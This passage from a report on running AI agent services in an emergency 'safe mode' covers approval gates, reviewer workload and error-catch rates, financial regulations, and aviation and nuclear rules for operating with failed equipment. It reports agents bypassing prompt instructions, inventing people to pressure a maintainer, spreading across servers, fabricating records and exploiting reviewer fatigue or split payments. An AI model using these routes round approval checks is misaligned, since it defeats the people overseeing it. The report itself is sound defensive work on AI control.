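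The $20 refund is the hardest case to decide. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends a minute on each refund, each check costs 50 cents. Assuming the reviewer catches every error and a wrong refund loses the full $20, checking pays for itself only when at least 2.5% of refunds are wrong. On a normal day, a shop with a reliable agent would reasonably let such refunds through without a check. In an emergency nobody knows the error rate, and one fault can produce thousands of wrong refunds, so safe mode should hold them for approval. The case for checking changes to bank details is much stronger. If two people at the same hourly rate each spend ten minutes on a change that puts $50,000 at risk, the check costs $10 and pays for itself when one change in 5,000 is fraudulent.

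Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests in a similar way, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. It may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases. Dayos lets the agent handle password resets and access requests alone because it considers them reversible. But an attacker who gets a password reset can read the whole account before anyone reverses it, and Dayos audits these actions only every two weeks. In safe mode, password resets and access requests should both need approval.

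The operator, not the model, should decide which actions need approval. IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The software also has to check the contents of each request, since the same "update record" function can correct a phone number or redirect a supplier's payments. This is impractical for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because the software cannot tell from a click what it will do, so safe mode should switch these agents off. IMDA also recommends denying any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy.

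The operator must also ask the right person for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* explains that a man in Melbourne had asked the assistant to move him up the list. The gym's booking system did not check whether one member was allowed to cancel another's reservation, so the assistant was able to cancel the one ahead of his, moving him from fourth place to third. It could not undo the cancellation. Asking the user for approval would have meant asking the person who stood to gain. Only the gym had the authority to cancel that place, and its server should have rejected the request.

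### How a sound approval gate works

Suppose an agent reports that a timber supplier has changed banks and asks to replace the supplier's account number. The agent can write this request but has no password for the accounts system. A separate program stores the request, and only that program can make the change. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who are moving approval outside the AI system in this way, so that nobody can single-handedly request, approve and carry out a payment.

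The gate then reads the accounts system and shows the approver the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, and the $50,000 in unpaid invoices that would be paid into the new account. None of this comes from the model. The model's explanation can appear underneath, labelled as such, because the approver needs to know what to check.

Raw requests can be hard to read, so Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy translates complex commands into plain language. In one of IMDA's examples, it describes a long database command as a backup that will not modify the original. But if the same model writes the command and the explanation, one fault can make both wrong, so ordinary software should supply the facts wherever it can.

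When the approver accepts, the gate computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the request. It computes the hash again just before making the change and rejects the request if anything differs, even one digit of the account number. It should also reject expired or already used approvals, and require a new approval if the sum at risk has grown since the approver reviewed the request.

In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. To reduce the danger of permanent permission, CodeBuddy prompts the user again when an approved command looks riskier than before, for instance when one that used to fetch documentation now also writes an unexpected file. The operator should cancel all standing approvals when safe mode begins, because people gave them while they still trusted the model.

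If nobody answers, the gate should reject the request, which is also IMDA's recommended default when supervisors are unreachable. This requires a deadline. For example, the operator might give the first approver 30 minutes and a deputy another 30, then reject the request and tell whoever is waiting for it. Rejection can also do harm. If an agent asks to block a stolen bank card, rejecting the request leaves the card usable, so the gate should also alert someone who can block it directly.

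Two people should approve a change of bank details, and neither should be the person who requested it. Each should decide without seeing the other's answer, and one of them should telephone the supplier on a number already on file. The gate has to check both identities against the staff directory, because an agent could invent a second approver, just as the agent in AISI's July runs invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

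### Ways round a working gate

A limit on single actions does not stop an agent from taking many small ones. Suppose a shop cannot review every refund and lets its agent pay up to $50 without approval. The agent could make 5,000 refunds of $20, paying out $100,000 without ever reaching the limit. A cap on the running total prevents this. If all the shop's agents together may refund $500 a day without approval, the shop can lose no more than that to unapproved refunds in a day. The combined risk of several permissions is harder to limit. An agent might read a staff list, create a shared folder and invite an outside address to it. Each step would look harmless, but together they could expose the list. The operator can write rules for the combinations it foresees, but it will miss others.

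An approver can also accept a plan without foreseeing every action the agent will take under it. IMDA suggests that a person might edit the agent's plan before complex work starts, which is a good way to catch misunderstandings early. But a plan to "bring the supplier records up to date" could cover 40 harmless corrections and one new bank account. Approving the plan should let the agent begin, with separate approval still required for each consequential step.

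People bypass approval checks when they find them tedious. Someone clicks "always allow", a manager approves the whole queue before going home, or two colleagues share a login so that one of them can give both approvals. To prevent alert fatigue, CodeBuddy lets users and organisations loosen the default permissions for low-risk projects, which is reasonable in normal times. In safe mode, the software should accept only settings stricter than the operator's, remove any "always allow" button and require a separate sign-in for each approver. If these measures slow reviewers so much that they cannot keep up, the operator should let the agents attempt less, because tired reviewers may approve requests without reading them.

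### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The article requires approval before an action only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, in which case two qualified people must separately confirm the match. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

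For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but what that means in practice is unclear. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Another company might let its agent reject candidates while a supervisor watches a dashboard with a stop button. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions of that kind, but Article 14 itself does not specify whether the dashboard would be enough.

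Article 14 does not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a date of August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most refunds, emails and code merges, because the systems that handle them are not high-risk under the Act.

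The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued draft guidance in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker, it called for human approval or dual authorisation when an agent's transaction exceeds a threshold value. Firms also need to track a running total, or an agent can avoid the threshold by splitting one large payment into several small ones. AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports that the final guidance urges firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that they may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

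Singapore's framework for finance comes closest to a design for the approval gate itself. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* (2026), a structured record sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence before an action runs. The software checks the agent's identity against a register and the action against the bank's rules. It then denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it or "observes" it, and enters the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Fintech News Singapore explains that an observed action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. In safe mode, a bank should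 escalate consequential actions that it would normally observe, because monitoring cannot reverse a payment.

Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a post for a company that sells monitoring software, lists SAFR's five factors for choosing among these outcomes: reversibility, the money involved, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. Novelty is useful in an emergency because nobody may yet know what the fault looks like, but Boksic notes that it can be judged only against a record of normal behaviour. A fallback model may work differently from the model it replaces, so many of its ordinary actions could look new on the first day. The bank can avoid some of these false alarms by recording the fallback's behaviour in rehearsals.

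Banks using SAFR can have the agent produce the record itself or have a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is safer in an emergency because it does not rely on the suspect model's account of its own actions. According to Boksic, the white paper warns that hostile instructions could make an agent fabricate an internally consistent record. It also criticises the current practice of escalating by email or dashboard flag, without a deadline or audit record.

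SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment when asked whether it would become mandatory. Each bank also writes its own rules and risk thresholds, so one bank's software might escalate a $50,000 transfer that another's would execute automatically.

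## How many approvals people can give and how many errors they catch

Somebody has to answer every request that an approval gate holds. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents and each proposes 30 actions an hour, which makes 60,000 actions an hour. If 2% of them are consequential, the gate holds 1,200 an hour. At three minutes each, those take 60 hours to review, so the company needs 60 people reviewing at any moment. To cover nights and weekends, it needs 252 people working 40 hours a week, not allowing for breaks and holidays.

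The answer depends heavily on two guesses. The table shows how many people must be reviewing at once for the same 60,000 actions.

| Share of actions held | Approvals an hour | 30 seconds each | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 2.5 | 15 | 50 |
| 2% | 1,200 | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 25 | 150 | 500 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 50 | 300 | 1,000 |

Safe mode raises the share of actions that need human approval, because the operator cancels standing approvals and holds small refunds that it used to let through. The operator may be tempted to compensate by giving reviewers less time for each approval, which makes them miss more errors.

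### Why waits grow so steeply

Requests arrive unevenly, so reviewers need spare time to absorb the bunches. Suppose only one specialist can judge changes to suppliers' bank details, and each review takes three minutes on average. Let ρ be the specialist's load, meaning the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time, and let *L* be the average number of requests waiting or under review. The standard model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. A new request then finds an average of *L* others ahead of it and spends an average of *L* + 1 review times in the system. The average number of items in any stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there, so *L* = ρ(*L* + 1), which gives *L* = ρ/(1 − ρ). The average wait before a review begins is 3ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes.

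| Requests an hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | almost 5 hours |

Increasing the load from 18 to 19 requests an hour doubles the wait. If the gate rejects any request that nobody has answered within 30 minutes, many legitimate ones will then expire.

A large pool of interchangeable reviewers does much better, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. By the same model, if 65 people handled 1,200 requests an hour, each request would wait about 15 seconds on average, even though the reviewers would be busy 92% of the time. But a pool fails with little warning. The 65 people can complete 1,300 reviews an hour. If the share of held actions rises from 2% to 3%, 1,800 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 500. After 78 minutes, a new request faces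 a 30-minute wait.

### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its users for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only 1% were dangerous. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of single permission requests. About 62% have at some time bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

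People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the same study found that this share passes 40% by the time a user has had 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch and step in. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but an interruption comes too late to stop a payment.

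The most discouraging evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low refusal rate. The drop within sessions may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since hurried people get there sooner.

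People did much better in two experiments where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has quietly built from the raw invoices. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups of 20, and each group saw a different approval screen, which is something a real product could change.

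| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

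Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last step only rearranged them, and its effect is uncertain. The estimate was an eight-point improvement, with a 95% interval from four points worse to 20 points better. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent about 142 seconds on the whole day, or eight seconds per action. They were most lenient when the assistant seemed helpful. Thirty of them let it call the airport to confirm a flight, while 12 let it read private messages.

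*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people supervising an agent on screen avoid *dark patterns*, interface tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Its 22 participants met 16 such tricks, half while using websites themselves and half while watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could stop. Averaged over the 16 tricks, they avoided the trick 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. But as supervisors, their attention narrowed to the path the agent took, and they still missed two thirds of the cases in which a site disguised relevant information.

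A clearer display of an agent's work can give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display on 12 people. With it, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Several justified a wrong verdict by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

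This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because the machine made it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review earlier research on it and on anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They argue more broadly that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. Their position paper has no new data, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

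### When the model argues for its own request

An agent's justification is written to win the reviewer's approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at AISI and Oxford, reports four experiments on how persuasive AI can be in conversation, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. In the last experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average gift by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

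These people were discussing politics or charity, typically for 10 to 14 minutes, with no records to check. A reviewer approving an agent's action can look up details such as an account number, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but two of its causes might. Persuasion followed the number of factual claims more closely than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell who was misleading them (the correlation between false claims and a sense of having heard lies was 0.05).

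The AI lost its lead over the debaters when it was limited to about 50 words a message at human typing speed, so an operator should cap the length of an agent's justification. But these limits only reduced the AI to the level of debaters who had trained against it, and those debaters still moved opinion by almost ten points.

Hiding the justification until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision from the facts is safer and also guards against anchoring. No experiment has tested this order for approvals, but the design of Anthropic's automated reviewer gives some support. That system sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. It was worse at judging overreaching actions when the engineers also showed it the explanations and the results of earlier commands.

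### What the reviewing costs

At $30 an hour, the 60 reviewers in the example cost $1,800 an hour, or $43,200 a day. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts oversight at 70–75% of variable costs for a bank's customer-service agent. This is a consultancy's rule of thumb, which McKinsey attributes to its "experience so far". The Business Times column that quotes it adds that the figures will differ across workflows.

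McKinsey explains that oversight is expensive because risk specialists, who cost more than clerks, often do the reviewing. For bank customer onboarding, it expects them to review 10–20% of an agent's runs. They would review more in safe mode. If oversight started at 70% of variable costs and its cost tripled while other costs stayed the same, its share would rise to 88%.

Reviewing's share of total costs may also fall because other costs rise. Bautzer, in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, reports a McKinsey estimate that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, because agents that talk to one another use tokens quickly. An operator should budget for reviewer-hours directly, since a percentage of a changing total is a poor guide to how many people to call in.

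### How many bad actions get through in a day

The 2,000 agents produce 28,800 requests for approval a day. If 1% of these are harmful, that is 288 harmful requests a day. The table applies the catch rates from the experiments.

| Source of the catch rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests approved a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 75.8% | 70 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 116 |
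| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 158 |
| Anthropic, early in a session | about 17% | 239 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 274 |

The results vary widely partly because the share of unsafe requests differed. Half of the requests in the first experiment were unsafe, as were 39% in Yan's. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, which is more like real work. But reviewers in an emergency would know that something had gone wrong and would have three minutes for each request. For a trained team, Anthropic's figures are probably too pessimistic and the others too optimistic.

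The fall in attention lowers the catch rate over a full shift. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request decides 160 in eight hours. If they catch 17% of the bad requests among the first 50 and 5% among the other 110, they catch about 9% overall. At that rate, 263 of the day's 288 bad requests get through.

A surge in requests increases harmful approvals more than proportionally, because more harmful requests arrive and reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that the 60 reviewers catch 60% of harmful requests when they have three minutes for each. If requests then rise by half, reviewers have only two minutes for each and their catch rate drops to 40%. The number of harmful requests approved rises from 115 to 259 a day. Attackers could cause such a surge deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)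 notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to induce approval fatigue.

Strict reviewing also blocks legitimate requests. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who saw the best screen refused 14% of them. At that rate, the company's reviewers would turn down about 4,000 legitimate requests a day.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking less often did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. One group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had already let the harmless actions through. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules for what the agent could do and saw about 11 prompts. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their block rate was 20 percentage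 points lower than that of people who reviewed every action one by one.

The experiment lasted only minutes, so it could not show any relief from fatigue, but the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts suggests that some relief is possible. The surest way to reduce fatigue is to let the agents do less. With 500 agents instead of 2,000, the company needs 15 reviewers at a time instead of 60 and can give each request the full three minutes.

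**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers but do not test it. By Anthropic's figures, reviewers who stopped after 50 requests would keep catching 17% of harmful requests, and 239 would get through instead of 263. This would take 576 short stints a day instead of 180 full shifts. Rotation is worthwhile where staff can return to other work between stints, but most harmful requests would still get through.

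The evidence is strongest for a second automated check, though much of it comes from a company describing its own product. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach from inside the company. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate it would block roughly 114 of the example's legitimate requests a day, and perhaps more, since consequential requests are harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues' own monitor, which traces where each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

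People add little to such a check. In Anthropic's counts, the automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Because the testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, together they would let through 10%, or about 30 of the day's 288 harmful requests, compared with 32 for the reviewer alone.

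In safe mode, the check should be able to refuse requests but not approve them. If it only flags doubtful requests to a person, Yan's result suggests that many of the bad actions will still go ahead. The check also has to run on a model unrelated to the suspect model, whereas Anthropic's check ran on one of its own Claude models. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

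**Planted test cases.** Once an automated check has removed most of the harmful requests, roughly one in every 900 requests that reach reviewers will be harmful, so each reviewer will see one every five or six shifts. It is hard to stay attentive at that rate, and the operator would not notice a lapse. The gate can insert fake harmful requests, which it never carries out even if a reviewer approves them. Adding 288 a day increases the reviewing work by about 1%. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about six points either way. That is precise enough to judge the team each day, but not an individual reviewer, who would see only one or two fakes in a shift.

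Anthropic's use of planted commands showed that they can measure testers' performance, but it did not examine whether they also make reviewers more alert, and this remains unproven. The operator should decide beforehand what score is too low and how to respond to one. The natural response is to cut the number of agents until the score recovers.

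## Rules agreed in advance, as airlines and nuclear plants have them

An operator who has to set the minimum number of reviewers during an emergency will be tempted to accept however many are on duty. Airlines and nuclear plants make such decisions in advance, with written rules on which equipment may be out of service, what precautions make up for it, and how long they may keep operating.

### What an aircraft may fly without

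Airlines set out their rules in a document called the minimum equipment list. US airlines have used it since 1953, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It is based on the finding that an aircraft can stay as safe as its design requires without all of its equipment working. For example, a flight that will meet no ice does not need its de-icing system.

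The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes two lists. FAA specialists draw up a master list for each type of aircraft, starting from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which the FAA must approve. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient, and it must replace vague conditions with exact ones. For example, where the master list has "as required" by the regulations for a distance-measuring unit, an acceptable airline entry would let the aircraft fly without the unit only below 24,000 feet.

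Any equipment that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the airline's list of items that may be out of order. Wings, engines and landing gear are not on the list, so an aircraft cannot leave with one of them broken. It also stays on the ground if a broken part affects airworthiness and nobody thought to list it.

Many entries require a compensating procedure. Mechanics may have to lock a valve shut, or the crew may have to plan a route along standard airways because satellite navigation is out. Each entry also has a repair deadline.

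| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry specifies | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

The day of discovery does not count, so a category B fault recorded on the morning of 26 January must be repaired by the end of 29 January. The European regulator, EASA, uses the same three periods. An American airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

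An example with an invented rate shows why the deadlines differ so much. Suppose the crew needs a certain backup on one day in 1,000. If the backup is out for three days, the chance of needing it is about 0.3%. Over 10 days the chance is about 1%, and over 120 days about 11%. A 120-day deadline is therefore acceptable only for equipment whose absence would do little harm.

The list applies only until take-off. If a fault occurs in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists, and the airline must repair or formally defer the fault before the next departure.

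### The deferred fault on Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 leaving Madrid for Gran Canaria turned back before take-off because a probe that measures the outside air temperature was overheating. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it, should run only in flight. Mechanics disconnected the heater and released the aircraft under the minimum equipment list, which allowed flights without it when no icing was expected. On the second attempt, the crew did not extend the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The aircraft crashed just after take-off, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

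The heater and the alarm both depend on a relay that signals whether the aircraft is on the ground. In flight, the heater is on and the alarm is off. A relay that wrongly signalled "in flight" could therefore have overheated the probe and silenced the alarm. If so, the overheating was a symptom of a much more serious fault, and disconnecting the heater stopped the overheating but left the fault in place.

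Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, found that the flaps and slats were not extended, that the alarm did not sound and that the crew had not used their checklists properly. It could not reliably determine why the alarm failed. The relay remains a possible explanation, so the deferral may have hidden the cause of the accident.

Either way, the list was weak because its entry dealt with a heater that was not available, while this heater was running when it should have been off. Mechanics could follow the entry without finding out why. Before deferring a fault, staff can ask what else depends on the same relay, power supply or software, and test that. This takes less work than fully diagnosing every minor fault, which would defeat the purpose of the list. On the MD-82 it would have meant testing the alarm, although the test might still have missed an intermittent fault.

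### What a reactor may run without

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, and their operating licences include technical specifications. The *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, an NRC training text, describes the main parts of these specifications.

Safety limits, such as the maximum pressure in the cooling system, protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. Automatic protection must act before the plant reaches the limit.

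A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance at which a nuclear plant may run without restriction. When a plant falls below it, the operator must take a specified action by a set deadline. In an example from the NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, staff have seven days to repair one failed subsystem. If they miss the deadline, they must stop the reactor within six hours and cool it down fully within 36. More serious failures have shorter deadlines. A reactor with no working emergency diesel generator must shut down within 12 hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*.

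Surveillance requirements are regular tests that show whether the equipment still works. One example in the standard specifications is an instrument check every 12 hours, an interval staff may extend by up to a quarter, to 15 hours. Without such tests, a standby pump could be broken for months before anyone tried to use it.

The rules also cover situations that their writers did not foresee. If a plant fails to meet a limiting condition and no listed action fits, or staff cannot complete the action in time, a general clause called LCO 3.0.3 applies. Staff must begin to act within one hour. For a Westinghouse plant, all the deadlines run from the moment the clause applies:

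- within 7 hours, hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot
- within 13 hours, hot shutdown, at a lower temperature
- within 37 hours, cold shutdown

If staff fix the problem during the shutdown, they may stop and return to normal operation. Under the *U.S. EPR GTS*, the specifications for another reactor design, operators may not use the shutdown clause for convenience, such as by routinely taking duplicate systems out of service together.

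### How nuclear deadlines get longer

An immediate shutdown has its own risks. The NRC has accepted completion times of 24 hours for several systems so that staff could make repairs and avoid those risks, but only eight hours for certain relief valves. The argument is reasonable, but it always supports a longer deadline, and operators also save money when a plant keeps running.

The NRC handles requests in two main ways. The first lets a plant with an approved programme calculate its own extension from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of the plant's parts to estimate the chance of an accident. The extended period can't exceed 30 days. Staff must recalculate it whenever the plant's condition changes, within 12 hours if the change was unplanned. Suppose a seven-day deadline is extended to 20 days and another component fails on day 12. If the new limit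 is ten days, it has already passed, and the shutdown deadlines start at once.

In the second, an industry body called the Technical Specifications Task Force writes a template for all plants of a type. Once the NRC has approved it, each operator can apply to use it without justifying the change again. This saves a lot of work, but a flaw in the template can spread to many plants. In March 2012 the NRC announced that plants could use its evaluation of the template for calculated extensions. In November 2016, while several plants' applications were under review, the NRC raised concerns about the template it had approved, according to the Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*. The NRC later approved a revised version.

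The owners of these plants openly seek looser rules. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) lists the benefits of approved changes under labels such as "Shortens Outages" and "Allows Less Stringent Testing". One change extends the time allowed to repair a reactor's shield building from 24 to 72 hours, but only after refuelling and before the reactor starts. This is sound because the fuel then gives off much less heat and contains less radioactive material. Still, dozens of such changes could together remove a safety margin, even if each has little effect alone.

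Even the general clause is changing. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, its one-hour preparation period appeared in the 1980s without explanation. The NRC later reasoned that operators need the hour to coordinate the loss of power with the grid. The task force argued that 24 hours was justified when the risk is low. The NRC's *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* records a discussion of how plants would apply a draft of the change, and the owners' group now lists a later version as approved. Operators have started to request it, as in the *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026).

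A rule page for an AI service should give the reason for each deadline. Without it, staff can't tell whether a proposed extension would remove a needless delay or the protection the deadline provides.

### A sample page for an AI service

The page below applies once an authorised person has ordered safe mode. It uses the company from the earlier example, whose 2,000 agents each send 0.6 approval requests an hour. Customers are already using the fallback model. The deadlines are judgement calls.

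| What is out of service | What may still run | Compensating measure | Deadline | What stops if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval staff below strength | 30 agents for each reviewer on duty | Call in deputies; refuse requests that nobody answers | 12 hours | All consequential actions by agents |
| Automated monitoring | Chat, and agents that cannot change other systems | A person reads a sample of the logs every hour | 4 hours | All agents |
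| Fallback model short of capacity | Listed critical customers first, others in a queue | Shorter answers; no overflow to the suspect model | 3 days | Agent functions and free accounts |
| Fallback model's safety tests out of date | Chat without tools | Current classifiers in front of the model | 3 days | The fallback model, until it passes |
| Feature-flag database unreachable | Chat, and tools already allowed | Engineers stand by to cut access by hand | 5 minutes | All tools |
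| Log of agents' actions not recording | Chat and drafting | None is good enough | None | Every action in other systems, at once |

The reviewers' workload determines the first entry. Thirty agents together send 18 requests an hour, which take one reviewer 54 minutes at three minutes each. If 45 reviewers are on duty, 1,350 agents may run and the other 650 must wait. The entry still needs a deadline because the reviewers will get tired.

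The capacity entry prohibits sending overflow requests to the suspect model. Suppose the fallback model can handle 60% of normal traffic and the listed customers account for 20%. The remaining customers, who normally send 80% of the requests, have to share the other 40%, so half of their requests fail or wait. Managers will then want to use the suspect model, which is still loaded and ready, so the rule is set before customers start complaining.

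The provider can handle extensions as airlines do, allowing one of at most the original length, only for the three-day entries, and telling someone outside the team within 24 hours. Entries with shorter deadlines should get no extension. Staff also need the page on paper or on a separate system. The FAA requires crews to have direct access to their list until take-off and does not accept a telephone or radio link as a substitute.

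The provider needs its own version of the nuclear plants' general clause for any failure of a control that is not on the page:

- within 15 minutes, agents start no new tasks
- within 1 hour, all tools are off, once ordinary software has completed any exchange already under way
- within 4 hours, only the listed critical customers have access, and only to chat
- within 24 hours, the service closes unless staff have understood the fault and written an entry for it

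These times can be much shorter than a reactor's because a hosted model doesn't have to cool down. It stops when the servers stop responding, and the hours give customers time to take over the work it was doing. The times also need to be shorter, because the July agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in about a third of the 37 hours a reactor operator has to finish shutting down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

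The strongest objection is that developers lack the experience with language models that engineers have with aircraft. The list for an aircraft type draws on decades of recorded failures in known parts. Anyone who proposes a new item must describe, among other things, the next most critical failure and the effect on the aircraft in an emergency. Nobody can supply that for a language model, because a model may behave well in a million sessions and badly when a rare trigger appears, and developers replace it before a long record builds up.

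AI services also lack an agreed definition of "working". The FAA treats a part as inoperative if it fails to do its job or to work consistently within its approved limits. Staff can test a pump against such limits, but no test shows that a model's aims are within limits, partly because the model may recognise the test.

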